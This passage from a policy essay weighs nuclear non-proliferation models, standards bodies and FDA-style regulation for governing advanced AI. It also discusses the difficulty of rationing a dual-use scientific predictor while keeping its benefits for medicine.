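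Several proposals therefore borrow parts of the nuclear system. "Chips for Peace", which Hatz attributes to Cullen O'Keefe, would have its members regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold chips from countries that stay out. "NPT+" would let a limited number of states hold advanced AI, under rules for using it and sharing the gains. Hatz notes that such clubs risk dividing the world into haves and have-nots. Resentment over that kind of division can last for decades. At the 2026 review conference, states without the bomb were still waiting for the disarmament that the treaty promised in 1968.

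AI Frontiers would drop the nuclear model and build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Afina and Lewis prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits and staged releases. Either approach would suit most AI products better than a nuclear-style agency. But an aviation regulator relies on airlines not wanting their planes to crash, and gives little protection against an operator who intends harm.

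In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich gives a reason not to dismiss an agency that would start out weak. She writes that the founders of the nuclear order were just as uncertain about the future, and some expected the bomb to spread whatever they did. They adopted the instruments that states would accept, which were not the most reliable ones available. Robichaud points out that the inspections took about three decades to become strong. The NPT had time to improve slowly because each new bomb took a state years to make, but open-weight developers are months behind the leading companies.

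### Rationing something that cures people

Most governments gave up little when they renounced nuclear weapons, because they had no use for them. Renouncing a predictor that could find new antibiotics would lead to more deaths every year. Poorer countries would have particular reason to object, since they would probably wait longest for the benefits. AI Frontiers makes the related point that a state can get closer to a bomb by training more physicists, yet nobody regulates physics degrees as weapons.

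Possession is also weaker evidence of harmful intent when a technology has many legitimate uses. A government without a licence for highly enriched uranium has few innocent reasons to hide some, so inspectors who find it have strong evidence of bad intentions. If 10,000 hospitals, universities and companies hold a powerful predictor and ten of them mean harm, finding it on someone's computer implies only a 1 in 1,000 chance that they are one of the ten.

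One way to ration a predictor would be to supply its answers but keep its weights. The United States has civil nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries, and under many of them partners receive reactor fuel and agree not to make their own. A predictor's owners could similarly let hospitals ask it about drugs without giving them the model. But hospitals would then depend on the owners. Iran has long defended its enrichment partly by arguing that foreign suppliers could cut it off, and a health ministry might have the same worry about an American company or LawZero.

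Klyman and Piliero think the nuclear system worked largely because the peaceful and military uses are clearly separate, while the same AI could help a chemist make a medicine or a nerve agent. The contrast is real, but they overstate how separate the nuclear uses are. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb fuel, and France separates plutonium to burn in power stations.

Röhrlich replies that governments drew the line between peaceful and dangerous uses through years of legal, technical and political bargaining, and that it was not inherent in the technology. Most proliferation crises have been arguments about where that line lay. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, and Iran has always described its enrichment as civilian. Even the 20 per cent boundary between low and highly enriched uranium is a convention that states had to agree on.

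For decades, many producers used weapons-grade uranium to make the medical isotope molybdenum-99, which hospitals use in tens of millions of scans a year. After long American pressure, the main producers switched to low-enriched uranium, and patients noticed no difference. Negotiators could try to draw similar lines for a predictor, for instance by allowing questions about drug toxicity but restricting questions about making viruses more infectious to a few supervised laboratories.

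Such a line would be harder to police, because instruments can measure the enrichment of uranium but not the purpose of a question. It would also interfere more with legitimate work. A medical scan works equally well whether its isotope came from highly enriched or low-enriched uranium, but a predictor that would not discuss what makes a virus more infectious would be less useful to people developing a vaccine against it.
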